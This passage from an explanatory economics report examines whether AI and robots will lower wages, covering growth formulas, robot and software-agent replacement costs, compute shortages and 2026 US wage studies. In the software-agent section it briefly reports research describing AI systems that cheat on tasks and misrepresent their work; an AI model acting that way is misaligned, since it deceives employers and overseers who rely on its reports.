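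Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that other firms lose when the task is automated. In the example with seven firms, the tax would be $30 a task and would reduce automation from 65 to 35 per cent of tasks. But officials would have to decide what counts as an automated task, and firms might move the work abroad. The tax would also delay the cheaper goods that automation makes possible. Giving workers shares in their own firms would reduce automation much less. If the seven firms gave workers a fifth of their profits, they would still automate 64.5 per cent of tasks, because their rivals would bear most of the lost sales.

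Stiefenhofer also proposes public or cooperative ownership of AI. Citrini Research's scenario includes a similar plan, in which a public fund would hold a claim on the returns from AI infrastructure and pay dividends to households. People's income would then grow with the machines' earnings. But a government that bought data centres at their full market price would be paying in advance for the profits it hoped to distribute, and one that paid less might discourage companies from building more. The fund would also have to keep reinvesting. If computers halve in price every two years and the fund pays out everything it earns, then after six years its original computers will be worth an eighth of what they cost.

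The main objection to public ownership is that a government that owned most of the compute would control both the country's production and most people's income. Dividing ownership among citizens would spread that power. But if people could sell their shares, those who needed money most would probably sell first, and ownership could become concentrated again.

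## Which scarcities decide whether wages fall

How much people would need dividends or benefits would depend on their pay. Full automation would shrink labour's share of income, but pay could still rise if output grew fast enough.

Trammell wrote his February 2025 essay on wages to show which assumptions lead to which result. Trammell and Korinek work through several of the same cases in the September 2025 revision of their review of growth theory. In both works, pay depends on what becomes scarce as machines multiply. Wages rise if people become scarce, but they can fall if the scarce input is land, energy or the equipment people work with.

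### Four formulas for an automated economy

Y, K and L again stand for output, capital and labour, and K now includes robots. A and B measure how productive capital and labour are.

| Output | Assumption | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Y = AK + BL | Machines are perfect substitutes for people, and nothing else limits output | Stays at B |
| Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))² | Machines can do everything, but people still add something different | Rises as machines multiply |
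| Y = √(AK + BL) | Machines are perfect substitutes for people, and both need something in fixed supply | Falls as machines multiply |
| Y = A(1 − z)K + (zK)^α × (BL)^(1 − α) | Robot-only firms and firms with human staff compete for capital | Falls as robots improve |

Suppose B is $30 an hour in the first formula. Ten times as many machines produce ten times as much, but one more person still adds $30, so the wage stays at $30. Trammell and Korinek compare such machines to immigrants with the same mix of skills as the existing population. These immigrants do not change wages once there is enough equipment for them too.

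Trammell argues that wages need not fall even if a robot could do a person's work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, because the price of electricity can rise instead. If a kilowatt-hour can do work worth $30, power companies can charge a lot for it. They will build more power plants, but under the first formula the extra electricity is as useful as the rest, so its value does not fall. Cheap robots in a single trade lower pay in that trade, because its customers want only so much of what it makes. For pay to fall across the whole economy, something has to make extra workers less productive everywhere.

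In the second formula, people become scarce. Suppose B is $10 an hour, and machines alone could produce as much as people alone. The wage is then $20 an hour, and labour receives half of all output. With a hundred times as many machines, the wage rises to $110 an hour, even though labour's share falls to 9 per cent.

Under the third formula, by contrast, four times as much work by people and machines only doubles output, so each worker adds half as much as before and the wage halves. The square root exaggerates this fall because it implies that owners of land or other fixed resources receive half of all income.

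A larger economy could also make everyone more productive by allowing more specialisation, which would raise wages. Trammell thinks this effect is weak, since opening the border between two similar countries doesn't increase output much in either. He thinks constant returns to scale are a reasonable approximation as long as the economy doesn't change too much.

### Robots that compete for capital

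In the fourth formula, z is the fraction of capital that goes to firms with human staff, and α is the share of those firms' income that pays for equipment. Investors move capital between the two kinds of firm until it earns the same in both. Trammell and Korinek show that the wage is then proportional to A^(−α/(1 − α)). If α is 1/3, the exponent is −1/2, so making robots four times as productive halves the wage.

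Suppose a delivery driver works with $160,000 of equipment, and capital earns 10 per cent a year. The driver and equipment produce $48,000 a year, of which $16,000 goes to the equipment's owners and the other two-thirds, $32,000, goes to the driver. Robot factories then become four times as productive and offer investors 40 per cent. Investors will no longer finance vans for 10 per cent, so employers cut back on equipment until the last dollar of it also earns 40 per cent. At that point each driver has only $20,000 of equipment and produces half as much as before, and the driver's pay has also halved, to $16,000.

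Better vans or software could make up for this. If α is 1/3, wages rise as long as the technology that helps human workers improves more than half as fast as robots. Workers in Restrepo's no-AGI zone would face the same difficulty if they needed equipment.

Trammell says the people who overlook this possibility are mostly economists. They reason that more productive capital cannot lower wages if machines help people even slightly and returns to scale are constant, but this is true only when all capital is alike. In an exchange with Barnett, who expects wages to be below subsistence in the long run, Trammell said he might be more pessimistic than Barnett because robots could draw capital away from human workers.

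If this were happening, the amount of equipment per human worker should fall in firms that still depend on people, while investment in robots and data centres grows and ordinary equipment becomes more expensive to finance. A fall in equipment per worker would not be enough evidence on its own, because it could also happen if equipment got cheaper or firms switched to work that needs less of it.

### Why a robot ten times cheaper does not cut pay by nine-tenths

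Trammell and Korinek also consider robots that work alongside people and use the same equipment. A robot costs 1/θ units of capital, so θ is the number of robots that one unit of capital buys. Once investors are building robots, output is:

Y = c × A × (θ^(1 − α) × K + θ^(−α) × L)

A is now general productivity, which helps people, robots and equipment alike, and c is a constant that depends only on α. The annual rental rate on a unit of capital is c × A × θ^(1 − α). A worker earns that rate divided by θ, or c × A × θ^(−α), so the wage equals the rental on the capital in one robot.

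Suppose a robot costs $300,000, capital earns 10 per cent a year, and α is 1/3. The robot earns $30,000 a year, and so does a person. Then the price of robots falls to $30,000.

| | Robot costs $300,000 | Robot costs $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment per worker, human or robot | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| Output per worker | $45,000 | $20,900 |
| Rental rate | 10% | 46% |
| Wage | $30,000 | $13,900 |

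A tenfold fall in the price of robots cuts the wage by 54 per cent, because capital now earns 4.6 times as much as before. If capital still earned 10 per cent, a robot, and therefore a person, would earn only $3,000. Cheap robots lead investors to build many more of them, and equipment becomes scarce. With α at 1/3, investors provide each worker with equipment worth half as much as a robot, so equipment per worker falls to a tenth of what it was. Workers are then less than half as productive, but each dollar of equipment earns 46 cents a year, and nobody would buy a robot that earned a lower return.

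General productivity would have to rise by a factor of 2.15 to bring the wage back to $30,000. To keep wages from falling, it has to grow about a third as fast as robots improve. If robots got 15 per cent cheaper every year, productivity would have to grow 5.6 per cent a year. Since the Industrial Revolution, technology has made workers in developed countries only about 2 per cent more productive each year.

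In this model, saving more does not lower the rental rate, because investors can add robots and equipment in the same proportion, but a shortage of land or energy could lower it. If the rate eventually fell back to 10 per cent, a $30,000 robot would earn $3,000, and so would a person. This is why pay eventually falls as fast as machine prices in Hanson's model, where returns to scale are decreasing and the return on capital settles at a steady level.

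*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) is more optimistic because it assumes that the interest rate stays the same. If markets are competitive, returns to scale are constant and the return on capital does not change, any extra output that new technology produces from the same inputs has to go to workers. With several kinds of worker and product, average pay still rises if capital goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have in most of the data. Caselli and Manning saw no clear reason for new technology to raise the interest rate, but robots that earn 46 per cent a year would be one. They also warn that their method is poorly suited to robots that can do everything people can.

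A lasting rise in real interest rates (rates after inflation) to well above 10 per cent, together with rapid growth in the number of robots, would therefore suggest that machines had started to draw capital away from human workers. Government borrowing can also raise rates, but not usually by that much or for that long. Low rates would be harder to interpret, since they could mean either that robots were still too expensive or that land had become scarce. The price of a robot that can do a whole job would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

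Trammell and Korinek found no sign of such a change in data up to 2025. Growth was not accelerating, and computers and software were not rapidly becoming a larger part of the capital stock. But they warn that if AI automates research first, the economy could change within a few years, with little sign of it in the data beforehand.

### Whether land and power would run short

Barnett expects land and energy to become scarce in the long run. Trammell and Korinek do not expect a hard limit of this kind in the foreseeable future, because owners of natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, found no trend in this share over the past half-century, even though the world's population doubled. If resources had become scarce and hard to replace, their owners' share should have grown.

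With a share of 5 per cent, crowding lowers wages slowly. If the share stays constant and technology does not improve, each doubling of people, robots and equipment lowers the wage by about 3.4 per cent. Halving the wage takes about 20 doublings, or a millionfold expansion.

Better technology offsets some of this, but it also encourages investors to build more machines. In Trammell and Korinek's model with land, if general productivity rises by 1 per cent a year, a fully automated economy grows by 20 per cent a year, compared with about 1.5 per cent without full automation. Crowding from the extra machines lowers wages by about 1 per cent a year, which cancels out the gain from technology, so wages stagnate. If technology improved only the machines, wages would fall.

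Wages could still rise if machines were slightly imperfect substitutes for people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which employers reduce the number of people per machine when people become 1 per cent more expensive relative to machines. Trammell and Korinek put it at no more than 1 today. Their formula implies that with a resource share of 5 per cent, and technology that improves only machines, wages rise as machines multiply if the elasticity is below 20. The long-run fall in wages therefore requires machines that can replace people almost perfectly. Estimates from today's economy cannot rule that out, because today's machines usually do only part of a job. A better test would examine how employers respond to changes in pay where an AI system can already do the whole job.

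The 5 per cent share could also rise if robots multiply. Eden and Kuruc argue that it will probably stay low because the human population is unlikely to grow far beyond its past size, but the number of robots has no such limit. Their measure covers energy, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture, but not the urban land that drives up rents for many workers.

The share may also have stayed low only because people kept finding ways to use fewer resources. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that energy is hard to replace in the short run but easier over longer periods. If machines multiplied faster than engineers found ways to save energy and land, the share would rise. If it reached 20 per cent, each doubling would lower the wage by 13 per cent, and five doublings would halve it.

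Sunlight is the main reason to expect plenty of energy. It delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. With enough energy, machines could also extract rare-earth metals, which are present in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust. But a factor of 5,000 is only about 12 doublings. If energy use doubled every 18 months, as output does in Hanson's model, then in less than 20 years it would match all the sunlight that reaches the surface. Solar panels would compete with farms for land well before then.

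AI is still far from using energy on that scale. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that AI uses a few per cent of American power, compared with 12 per cent for air conditioning. But data centres' power needs have been roughly doubling every year. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale electricity cost 76 per cent more in early 2026 than a year earlier. An independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase to data centres, while some industry observers blamed the grid operator's forecasts.

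Expensive electricity would do little to limit data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data centre costs $8.5 million a year for each megawatt of computing equipment. Its assumptions about power use and prices imply that electricity makes up only about 7 per cent of this, so a 76 per cent rise in the price of electricity would raise total costs by about 5 per cent. If power ran short, data centre owners could therefore outbid many households and factories, as Smith fears.

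Cheap automated goods would not necessarily drive up land rents, though. In the model in Song's *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), rents on scarce goods rise only if people spend less in total on machine-made goods. Suppose a household spends $2,000 a month on machine-made goods and their price halves. If it buys 50 per cent more of them, it spends $1,500 and has $500 left to bid for a better location. If it buys three times as much, it spends $3,000 and has less left for rent. The model does not include wages, so it only helps predict what a given wage could buy.

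The best evidence on land and energy would be how the resource share, including urban land, changes over several doublings of the number of robots and data centres. A steady rise would support Barnett. A few years of high electricity prices would not be enough, because power stations and mines take years to build.

### Workers whose skills machines copy well

Some workers can lose even if total wages rise. Imagine an economy with 100 clerks and 100 nurses, who all earn $40 an hour. Machines can do clerical work as well as a clerk can, but they cannot nurse. Output per hour, in dollars, is:

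Y = 80 × √(clerks + machines) × √nurses

With 300 machines, the economy has four times as much clerical work as before, and output doubles from $8,000 to $16,000 an hour. The nurses' pay doubles to $80 because their work has become scarce, while the clerks' pay halves to $20. Total wages rise from $8,000 to $10,000 an hour, and the owners of the machines receive the other $6,000.

Nursing skill plays the same role here as land does in the earlier case. Trammell and Korinek point out that a skill other workers cannot learn is also a fixed factor. When machines copy one group's skills, that group faces more competition for its work, and people whose skills are still scarce benefit.

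If all 100 clerks could become nurses, everyone would earn about $49 an hour, more than before the machines arrived. Caselli and Manning show that, under their assumptions, technology raises everyone's pay if workers can move freely enough between occupations to keep relative pay constant. Transfers between workers could also raise everyone's income. The nurses in the example gain $4,000 an hour in total and the clerks lose $2,000, so half of the nurses' gain would compensate the clerks without taxing the machines. But retraining helps only while machines cannot nurse, and many people cannot afford years without pay to learn a new profession.

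The workers who lose need not be the least skilled. *Automation and Polarization* (Acemoglu and Loebbing, 2026) analyses when machines take over tasks of medium complexity and leave people the simplest and most complex ones. This can happen if low-skilled workers are cheap and simple tasks are expensive to automate. A hotel might then use software for bookings and accounts but still employ cleaners and a manager. As the machines become more productive, mid-skilled workers' pay falls relative to that of both low-skilled and high-skilled workers. Minimum wages make this pattern less likely, because they give employers more reason to automate simple tasks as well.

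It is not yet clear whose skills AI copies best. According to studies that Trammell and Korinek cite, AI has narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers in coding, customer service, writing and legal analysis, but widened it in debating and among entrepreneurs in developing countries. These studies measure how well people work with AI, which can change without their pay changing.

Average pay in an occupation can also be misleading. If a firm replaces its lowest-paid clerks, the average for the remaining clerks rises even if none of them gets a raise. To see who gains and who loses, economists would have to follow the same people as they change jobs. In the example, the clerks would earn $49 an hour if all of them could learn nursing, but would still earn $20 if none could.

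## What an artificial worker costs to build and run

Forecasts of falling wages tie a person's pay to the cost of a machine that does the same work. An employer can estimate this replacement cost with one formula:

cost of an hour's human work = (purchase + interest + upkeep + energy + supervision) / (speed × success rate)

The items in the first bracket are in dollars per hour that the machine runs. Purchase, for example, is the machine's price divided by the hours it lasts. Speed and success rate are measured relative to a person. A machine that works at half a person's pace has a speed of 0.5, so replacing one hour of human work takes two machine-hours and costs twice as much as it would at a person's pace.

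### A humanoid robot

Suppose a humanoid robot costs $30,000 and works 5,000 hours a year, or almost 14 hours a day, for three years. It works at half a person's speed. Its owner pays 8 per cent interest and spends 10 per cent of the price on upkeep each year. The robot uses 500 watts, and electricity costs ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

| Item | Cost per hour of running |
|---|---|
| Purchase ($30,000 over 15,000 hours) | $2.00 |
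| Interest (8% a year on half the price, the average amount still owed) | $0.24 |
| Upkeep ($3,000 a year) | $0.60 |
| Energy | $0.05 |
| Total | $2.89 |
| Total for an hour's human work, at half speed | $5.78 |

The robot therefore does an hour's worth of human work for about $6, not counting supervision. A person who earned $6 an hour for 2,000 hours a year would make $12,000, less than the official American poverty line for someone living alone. But many garment workers in Bangladesh earn less than $1 an hour, so this robot would be far too expensive to replace them.

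Supervision can cost more than the robot. If one person on $30 an hour watches ten robots, that adds $3 to each hour a robot runs, and the cost of having robots do an hour's worth of human work rises from $6 to about $12. If every robot needs its own supervisor, that cost is $66, and the supervisor could do the same work for $30. Robots save money only if each supervisor can watch at least three.

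Failures raise the cost further. If a fifth of the robot's attempts fail and it has to start again, the $12 becomes about $15. The owner also has to pay for anything the robot breaks, such as a crate of glasses it drops.

Robot prices are easier to find than figures for working life or speed. The Chinese company Unitree advertised its small R1 humanoid from $5,900 in July 2025, and 1X began taking orders for a household robot, NEO, at $20,000 that October. China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) reported that by June 2026 prices were plummeting as production surged. Computing hardware need not be a large part of the price. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia was selling a developer kit for a robot's "brain" for $3,499, about 12 per cent of the price in the example. An affordable robot may still be unable to do the job.

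At $10,000, the robot in the example would do an hour's human work for about $2 before supervision. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites a growth model in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 would make output grow by 30 per cent a year. But with one supervisor for every ten robots, an hour's work would cost about $8, so cutting the robot's price from $30,000 to $10,000 would reduce the full cost by only a third. Interest rates could also rise, as they do in Trammell and Korinek's model when robots get cheaper. At a rate of 46 per cent, the $30,000 robot would cost about $8 an hour before supervision instead of $6.

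Estimates of humanoid robot shipments differ by a factor of two. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives two lower worldwide counts, 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese alliance's figure of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. The head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000 (Liao Yifan, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). The counts may use different definitions of a humanoid or a shipment.

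Even 40,000 robots would be a tiny workforce. If each worked 5,000 hours a year at half human speed, together they could replace about 50,000 people. Manufacturers were still using robots on trial factory lines.

Production could grow quickly, though. 80,000 Hours points out that American car factories switched to making military planes during the Second World War. It suggests that today's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could instead make between 100 million and 1 billion human-sized robots a year. If robot makers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double that number every year, they will reach 90 million a year in about eleven years. At the growth rate IDC reported, they would get there in less than five years, but industries rarely keep growing fivefold a year once they are large.

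### A software agent

In software, employers can compare the costs of human and AI work directly. Epoch AI describes a debugging task that takes a programmer an hour and costs $50 to $100 in pay. Official figures quoted by R&D World put the median pay of American software developers at $130,160 a year in May 2024, or about $63 an hour. For the same task, GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, would need between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost $1 to $10.

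Those prices cover only the AI's attempt. Suppose an attempt costs $5 and half of all attempts succeed. A programmer paid $63 an hour spends ten minutes checking each result, which costs $10.50. Success takes two attempts on average, so a finished task costs $31, including $21 for checking. If each check takes half an hour, the finished task costs $73, more than the $63 it would cost to have the programmer do it in an hour. Even free AI would then save nothing, because the two checks would also take an hour.

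Some mistakes also get past the check. If 2 in 100 accepted programs contain a fault that costs $1,000 to repair, that adds $20 to the average cost of a task. Employers can avoid most of these costs where a computer can test the result, which is one reason AI has spread so quickly in programming.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work or fail to finish, so people have to step in. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

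However, supervision is taking up less of people's time in at least one company. At Anthropic, AI completed 1 per cent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic knows its own models unusually well, so other employers probably have to supervise them more closely.

Cheap tasks can still add up to a large bill, because people give AI agents more to do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. Apple reportedly lets some engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). For comparison, the median American developer earns about $500 a day. In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would probably give engineers tokens worth half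 their base pay so that they could be "amplified 10 times" (Fortune, 2026). These companies are paying for AI on top of engineers' salaries, which suggests that, for now, they expect it to make engineers more productive rather than replace them.

### How fast a given ability gets cheaper

The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Better chips explain only a small part of this. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. That alone would cut the cost of a $5 task to about $3.40 after a year, while a ninefold fall would cut it to 56 cents. Much of the difference comes from smaller models that can do what only large ones could before, and from software that runs models more efficiently.

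Employers who always want the best model may not see their bills fall. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens in 2025. By May 2026, an employer who was happy with GPT-5's abilities could pay 60 per cent less per token by using the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, which cost $4 and scored about as well on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, cost $30, three times as much as GPT-5.

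The effect on a worker's pay depends on the price of the cheapest model that can do the job. Once a model can do everything an accounts clerk does, the clerk's employer has no reason to pay for a better one. The cost of replacing the clerk can then keep falling even while the best models get more expensive.

### Why the price can stay above the cost

While chips and power are scarce, AI companies can charge far more for an artificial worker than it costs to supply one. 80,000 Hours estimates that a chip costs about $2 an hour to run and could earn $20 or even $200 an hour if it could do a knowledge worker's job.

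Suppose a country has 10 million office jobs that pay $60 an hour, and a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run can do one person's work. If there are only 1 million chips, employers bid against each other until a chip rents for almost $60 an hour. Its owner makes about $58 of that, and nine million people keep their jobs at close to their old pay. If the number of chips grows past 10 million, their owners have to undercut one another, and the rent can fall toward $2. People who still want those jobs then have to accept similar pay. Until chips outnumber jobs, making them cheaper to run mainly increases their owners' profits.

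Epoch AI found signs of a growing shortage of computing capacity in May 2026. The number of tokens that the world's chips could produce was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold. According to *Data Insights*, capacity for the long tasks that AI agents do then grew faster, 4.6-fold in a year. If demand grew tenfold over the same period, it still roughly doubled relative to capacity. The demand figures are uncertain, partly because they combine tokens from large and small models.

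AI companies had already begun to ration their services. Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at other times. Epoch AI guesses that about half of what customers pay for OpenAI's GPT models is gross margin, the amount left after paying to run them. It thinks Kimi K2.6 sells for close to what it costs to run.

Such margins encourage companies to build more data centres. A site with a gigawatt of power, roughly enough for a million American homes, takes about two years to build. A shortage can last longer than that if AI keeps becoming capable of new jobs, because each new job adds demand for chips. During a shortage, customers can switch to smaller models for simpler tasks, so it best protects workers whom only the largest models can replace.

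### How many workers the chips could run

Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million Blackwell-generation chips by the end of 2025, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* Each can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common setting for AI. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, those chips match about 8.5 million brains, and adding Nvidia's older chips brings the total to more than 10 million brains. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) estimates that the AI chips produced worldwide in a single year are equivalent to 5 million Blackwells, or about 12 million brains by the same conversion.

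Nvidia's chips could therefore have run about 10 million artificial researchers in early 2026, but only on generous assumptions. The software would have to be capable of research and as efficient as a brain. Every chip would have to run at full speed all day, with none set aside for training new models. The result depends most on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. If a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, the range Restrepo cites, the same chips match only 10,000 to 1 million brains.

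Epoch AI avoided this problem by counting tokens. It estimated that OpenAI could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5 in 2025. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's daily output would match that of 80 million people. But on software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a working day, so the same output would match between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

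Epoch AI's central estimate was 7 million workers, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. When it instead assumed that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it got only about 100,000 workers from the same chips. Both estimates cover only tasks that GPT-5 could already do. Chan and colleagues think a single company could run millions or more AI systems as good as top researchers, if they cost about as much to run as today's systems.

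Training a model adds little to the cost of each worker when millions of copies are running. Seven million artificial workers, each doing eight hours of human work a day, would do about 20 billion hours of work in a year. If the model cost $10 billion to train and a better one replaced it after a year, training would add about 50 cents to the cost of each hour of work.

The computing power of Nvidia's installed chips has been doubling about every ten months, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, a stock of chips that can run 10 million artificial workers in early 2026 will grow enough to run 640 million in early 2031. Better software would raise the number further. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year because of efficiency gains. Chan and colleagues say that gains at the current pace would expand a fully automated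 research workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of American researchers took seventy years to grow that much.

Raising and training a person takes about 20 years and a lot of money. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that middle-income parents would spend about $234,000 on a child born in 2015 before the child turned 18. Spread over a working life of 80,000 hours, that is only about $3 an hour, not much more than the $2 an hour it costs to buy the robot in the first example.

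The spending on raising a human worker starts 18 years before the first day of work. An investor who paid for that upbringing at 8 per cent interest would need about $20 for every hour worked over the next 40 years to recover the money. Parents do not expect the money back, though slaveholders did count what it cost to raise enslaved children. Employers who need more workers immediately have to attract people from other jobs or other countries, but they can copy a trained AI model onto any spare chip within minutes.

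## What pay and employment show so far

By late 2026, software could do some tasks for a small fraction of a worker's pay, but people still did most paid work. If artificial workers were already lowering wages, the effect should appear first in the jobs where people use AI most. American data show some signs of this, mainly in what employers offer new staff, but they do not show wages in general falling toward the cost of a machine.

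### A labour share that was already falling

In the second quarter of 2026, American workers received 52.8 per cent of the income from business output outside farming. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that this was the lowest share since the official series began in 1947, and that profit margins were at a record high. After inflation, wages and salaries fell by 0.4 per cent in the year to June, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the American broadcaster CNBC.

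The labour share equals hourly pay divided by output per hour, so it falls when output per hour grows faster than pay. In the second quarter, output rose by 1.7 per cent and hours by 0.3 per cent, so output per hour rose by about 1.4 per cent, while pay after inflation was flat or slightly down. With flat pay, that increase would lower a labour share of 53 per cent to about 52.3 per cent.

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that these productivity gains largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of older automation, capital spending and slower hiring after firms took on too many people. The longer record supports him. The labour share fell by just over four percentage points in the four decades after 1980. Korinek and colleagues also cite an estimate that new tasks for people roughly kept pace with automation between 1947 and 1987,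 but made up for only about half of it over the next 30 years. As long as this decline continues, the labour share will keep setting record lows, even without a new cause. Daco does think AI has concentrated the gains in fewer firms, and he sees no reason for the decline to stop at 50 per cent.

The fall in real pay has ordinary explanations too. Oil prices pushed up inflation in the spring and summer of 2026, and pay growth was slowing to its usual pace after the large rises of the pandemic years. A shift in hiring from technology and professional firms to restaurants, hotels and health care, which pay less, also lowered average pay, but it can't explain the 0.4 per cent fall because that figure comes from an index that holds the mix of jobs constant.

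### The study behind the September headlines

*Study provides 'early evidence'* (Hale, 2026) reported in September that AI could be holding back American wage growth. The wording matches the subtitle of *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a July white paper from the investment firm Apollo Global Management that CNBC covered at about the same time. The white paper compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It measured exposure to AI with Anthropic's records of how people use its Claude models, whereas most earlier studies had relied on predictions of what AI could do. An occupation was highly exposed if people had used Claude for at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. Only 11 occupations met this test, including computer programmers, customer service representatives and data entry keyers.

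Economists call the method difference-in-differences. If real pay after 2023 is 1 per cent higher than before in exposed jobs and 8 per cent higher in other jobs, the estimated effect is a loss of about 7 per cent. Subtracting one change from the other removes lasting differences between occupations and shocks that hit all of them equally.

Edlich and Slok estimated a 6.7 per cent wage loss for exposed workers. This is a single gap between the average for 2015–22 and the average for 2023–25, so workers did not lose another 6.7 per cent every year, although Edlich and Slok describe it as slower wage growth. They put the cost at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

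The estimated loss of 6.7 per cent across the 11 exposed occupations depends heavily on the cutoff for exposure. If an occupation counts as exposed when people use Claude for 40 per cent of its tasks, the loss is 1.9 per cent. At 60 per cent of tasks, it is 1.7 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Seven of the 11 occupations meet the 60 per cent cutoff. If those seven lost 1.7 per cent, the other four must have lost about 15 per cent to produce the overall figure. The four are statistical assistants, software testers, financial analysts and database architects. If AI were the cause, the seven more exposed occupations should have lost more than these four.

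The paper's tables suggest a possible reason for this odd pattern. They include an estimate for blue-collar workers, which a comparison of exposed with unexposed jobs could not produce because none of the 11 exposed occupations is blue-collar. If the calculation instead used each occupation's exposure score, 6.7 per cent would be the gap between an occupation where nobody uses AI and one where people use it for every task. The 11 occupations would then have lost only about 3 per cent relative to the rest.

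A slow decline that began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 could also be mistaken for an effect of AI. If pay in the exposed jobs had fallen by 1.2 per cent a year relative to other jobs since 2015, this method would give a loss of about 6.7 per cent. The technology industry's slump after its pandemic hiring spree is another possible cause, since several of the 11 occupations are in software.

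Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute told CNBC that AI may well be holding down some wages but that the sample was too small to be convincing. He added that cheaper software leaves firms with money to spend on other workers. If that spending raised other workers' pay by 6.7 per cent and left programmers' pay unchanged, the estimate would be almost the same as if programmers had taken a 6.7 per cent cut. The method compares the two groups' pay, so it can't establish whether anyone became poorer.

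### Better evidence from starting pay

A second, broader study, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), compared jobs at the 10th percentile of the exposure ranking with jobs at the 90th. Pay in the more exposed jobs fell by 4.9 per cent relative to the others. In data from the workforce research firm Revelio Labs, the gap was 8.7 per cent for advertised pay and 10.8 per cent for starting pay. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash*, adds that starting pay fell most for junior staff and stayed flat or rose for senior staff.

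Any effect of AI on pay should appear first in starting pay. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, whereas new hires' pay moves almost one for one with productivity, according to research that Korinek and colleagues cite. The fall in junior starting pay is therefore the best evidence so far that AI has lowered some wages. The link to AI is still only a correlation, though, and the technology slump could explain part of the fall.

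The Dallas Fed, the Federal Reserve's regional bank for Texas and nearby areas, found no link between AI exposure and wage growth across 205 occupations. Average weekly pay in computer systems design had risen by 16.7 per cent since autumn 2022, compared with 7.5 per cent nationally. Junior pay could still have fallen, because averages rise when firms hire fewer beginners. Suppose a team has five senior programmers on $150,000 and five juniors on $80,000. If two juniors leave and the firm does not replace them, average pay rises by almost 8 per cent without anyone getting a raise.

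Researchers also disagree about which jobs are exposed. Lichtenberg describes a survey of nearly 14,000 workers, which found that the usual exposure scores explain only about half of the variation in who uses AI. The scores predicted that 61 per cent of medical secretaries would use it, but only 16.8 per cent did, because of privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes. Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, warns that most studies linking exposure to employment cannot separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that affects the economy. Both wage studies also use an official pay survey that makes it hard to tell when a change happened, because each year's figures combine three years of responses.

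### Whether jobs have held up

Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, argued for much of 2026 that AI had no visible effect on the labour market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, reports that Slok changed his mind in July and concluded that AI was lowering pay without reducing the number of jobs.

His own paper offers little support for the claim about jobs. Edlich and Slok estimate that employment in exposed occupations fell by about 6 per cent relative to other jobs, almost as much as pay, but the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between a fall of 21 per cent and a rise of 11 per cent. They therefore report no significant effect, though their result does not rule out large losses. Employment fell by 17 per cent for programmers and 14 per cent for data entry keyers, and rose by 8 per cent for market research analysts.

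The evidence that AI has not caused mass layoffs is better. *AI Is Retraining Workers, Not Replacing Them* (Slok, 2026) cites a New York Fed survey from August 2026 in which 34 per cent of service firms that used AI were retraining staff and only 4 per cent reported layoffs. New claims for unemployment insurance had stayed below 200,000 for two weeks in a row, which Berger (2026) considered very low in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*. The Chicago Fed found that employment had grown overall since 2019 in the occupations where AI is most applicable, though much of that growth may have come before ChatGPT.

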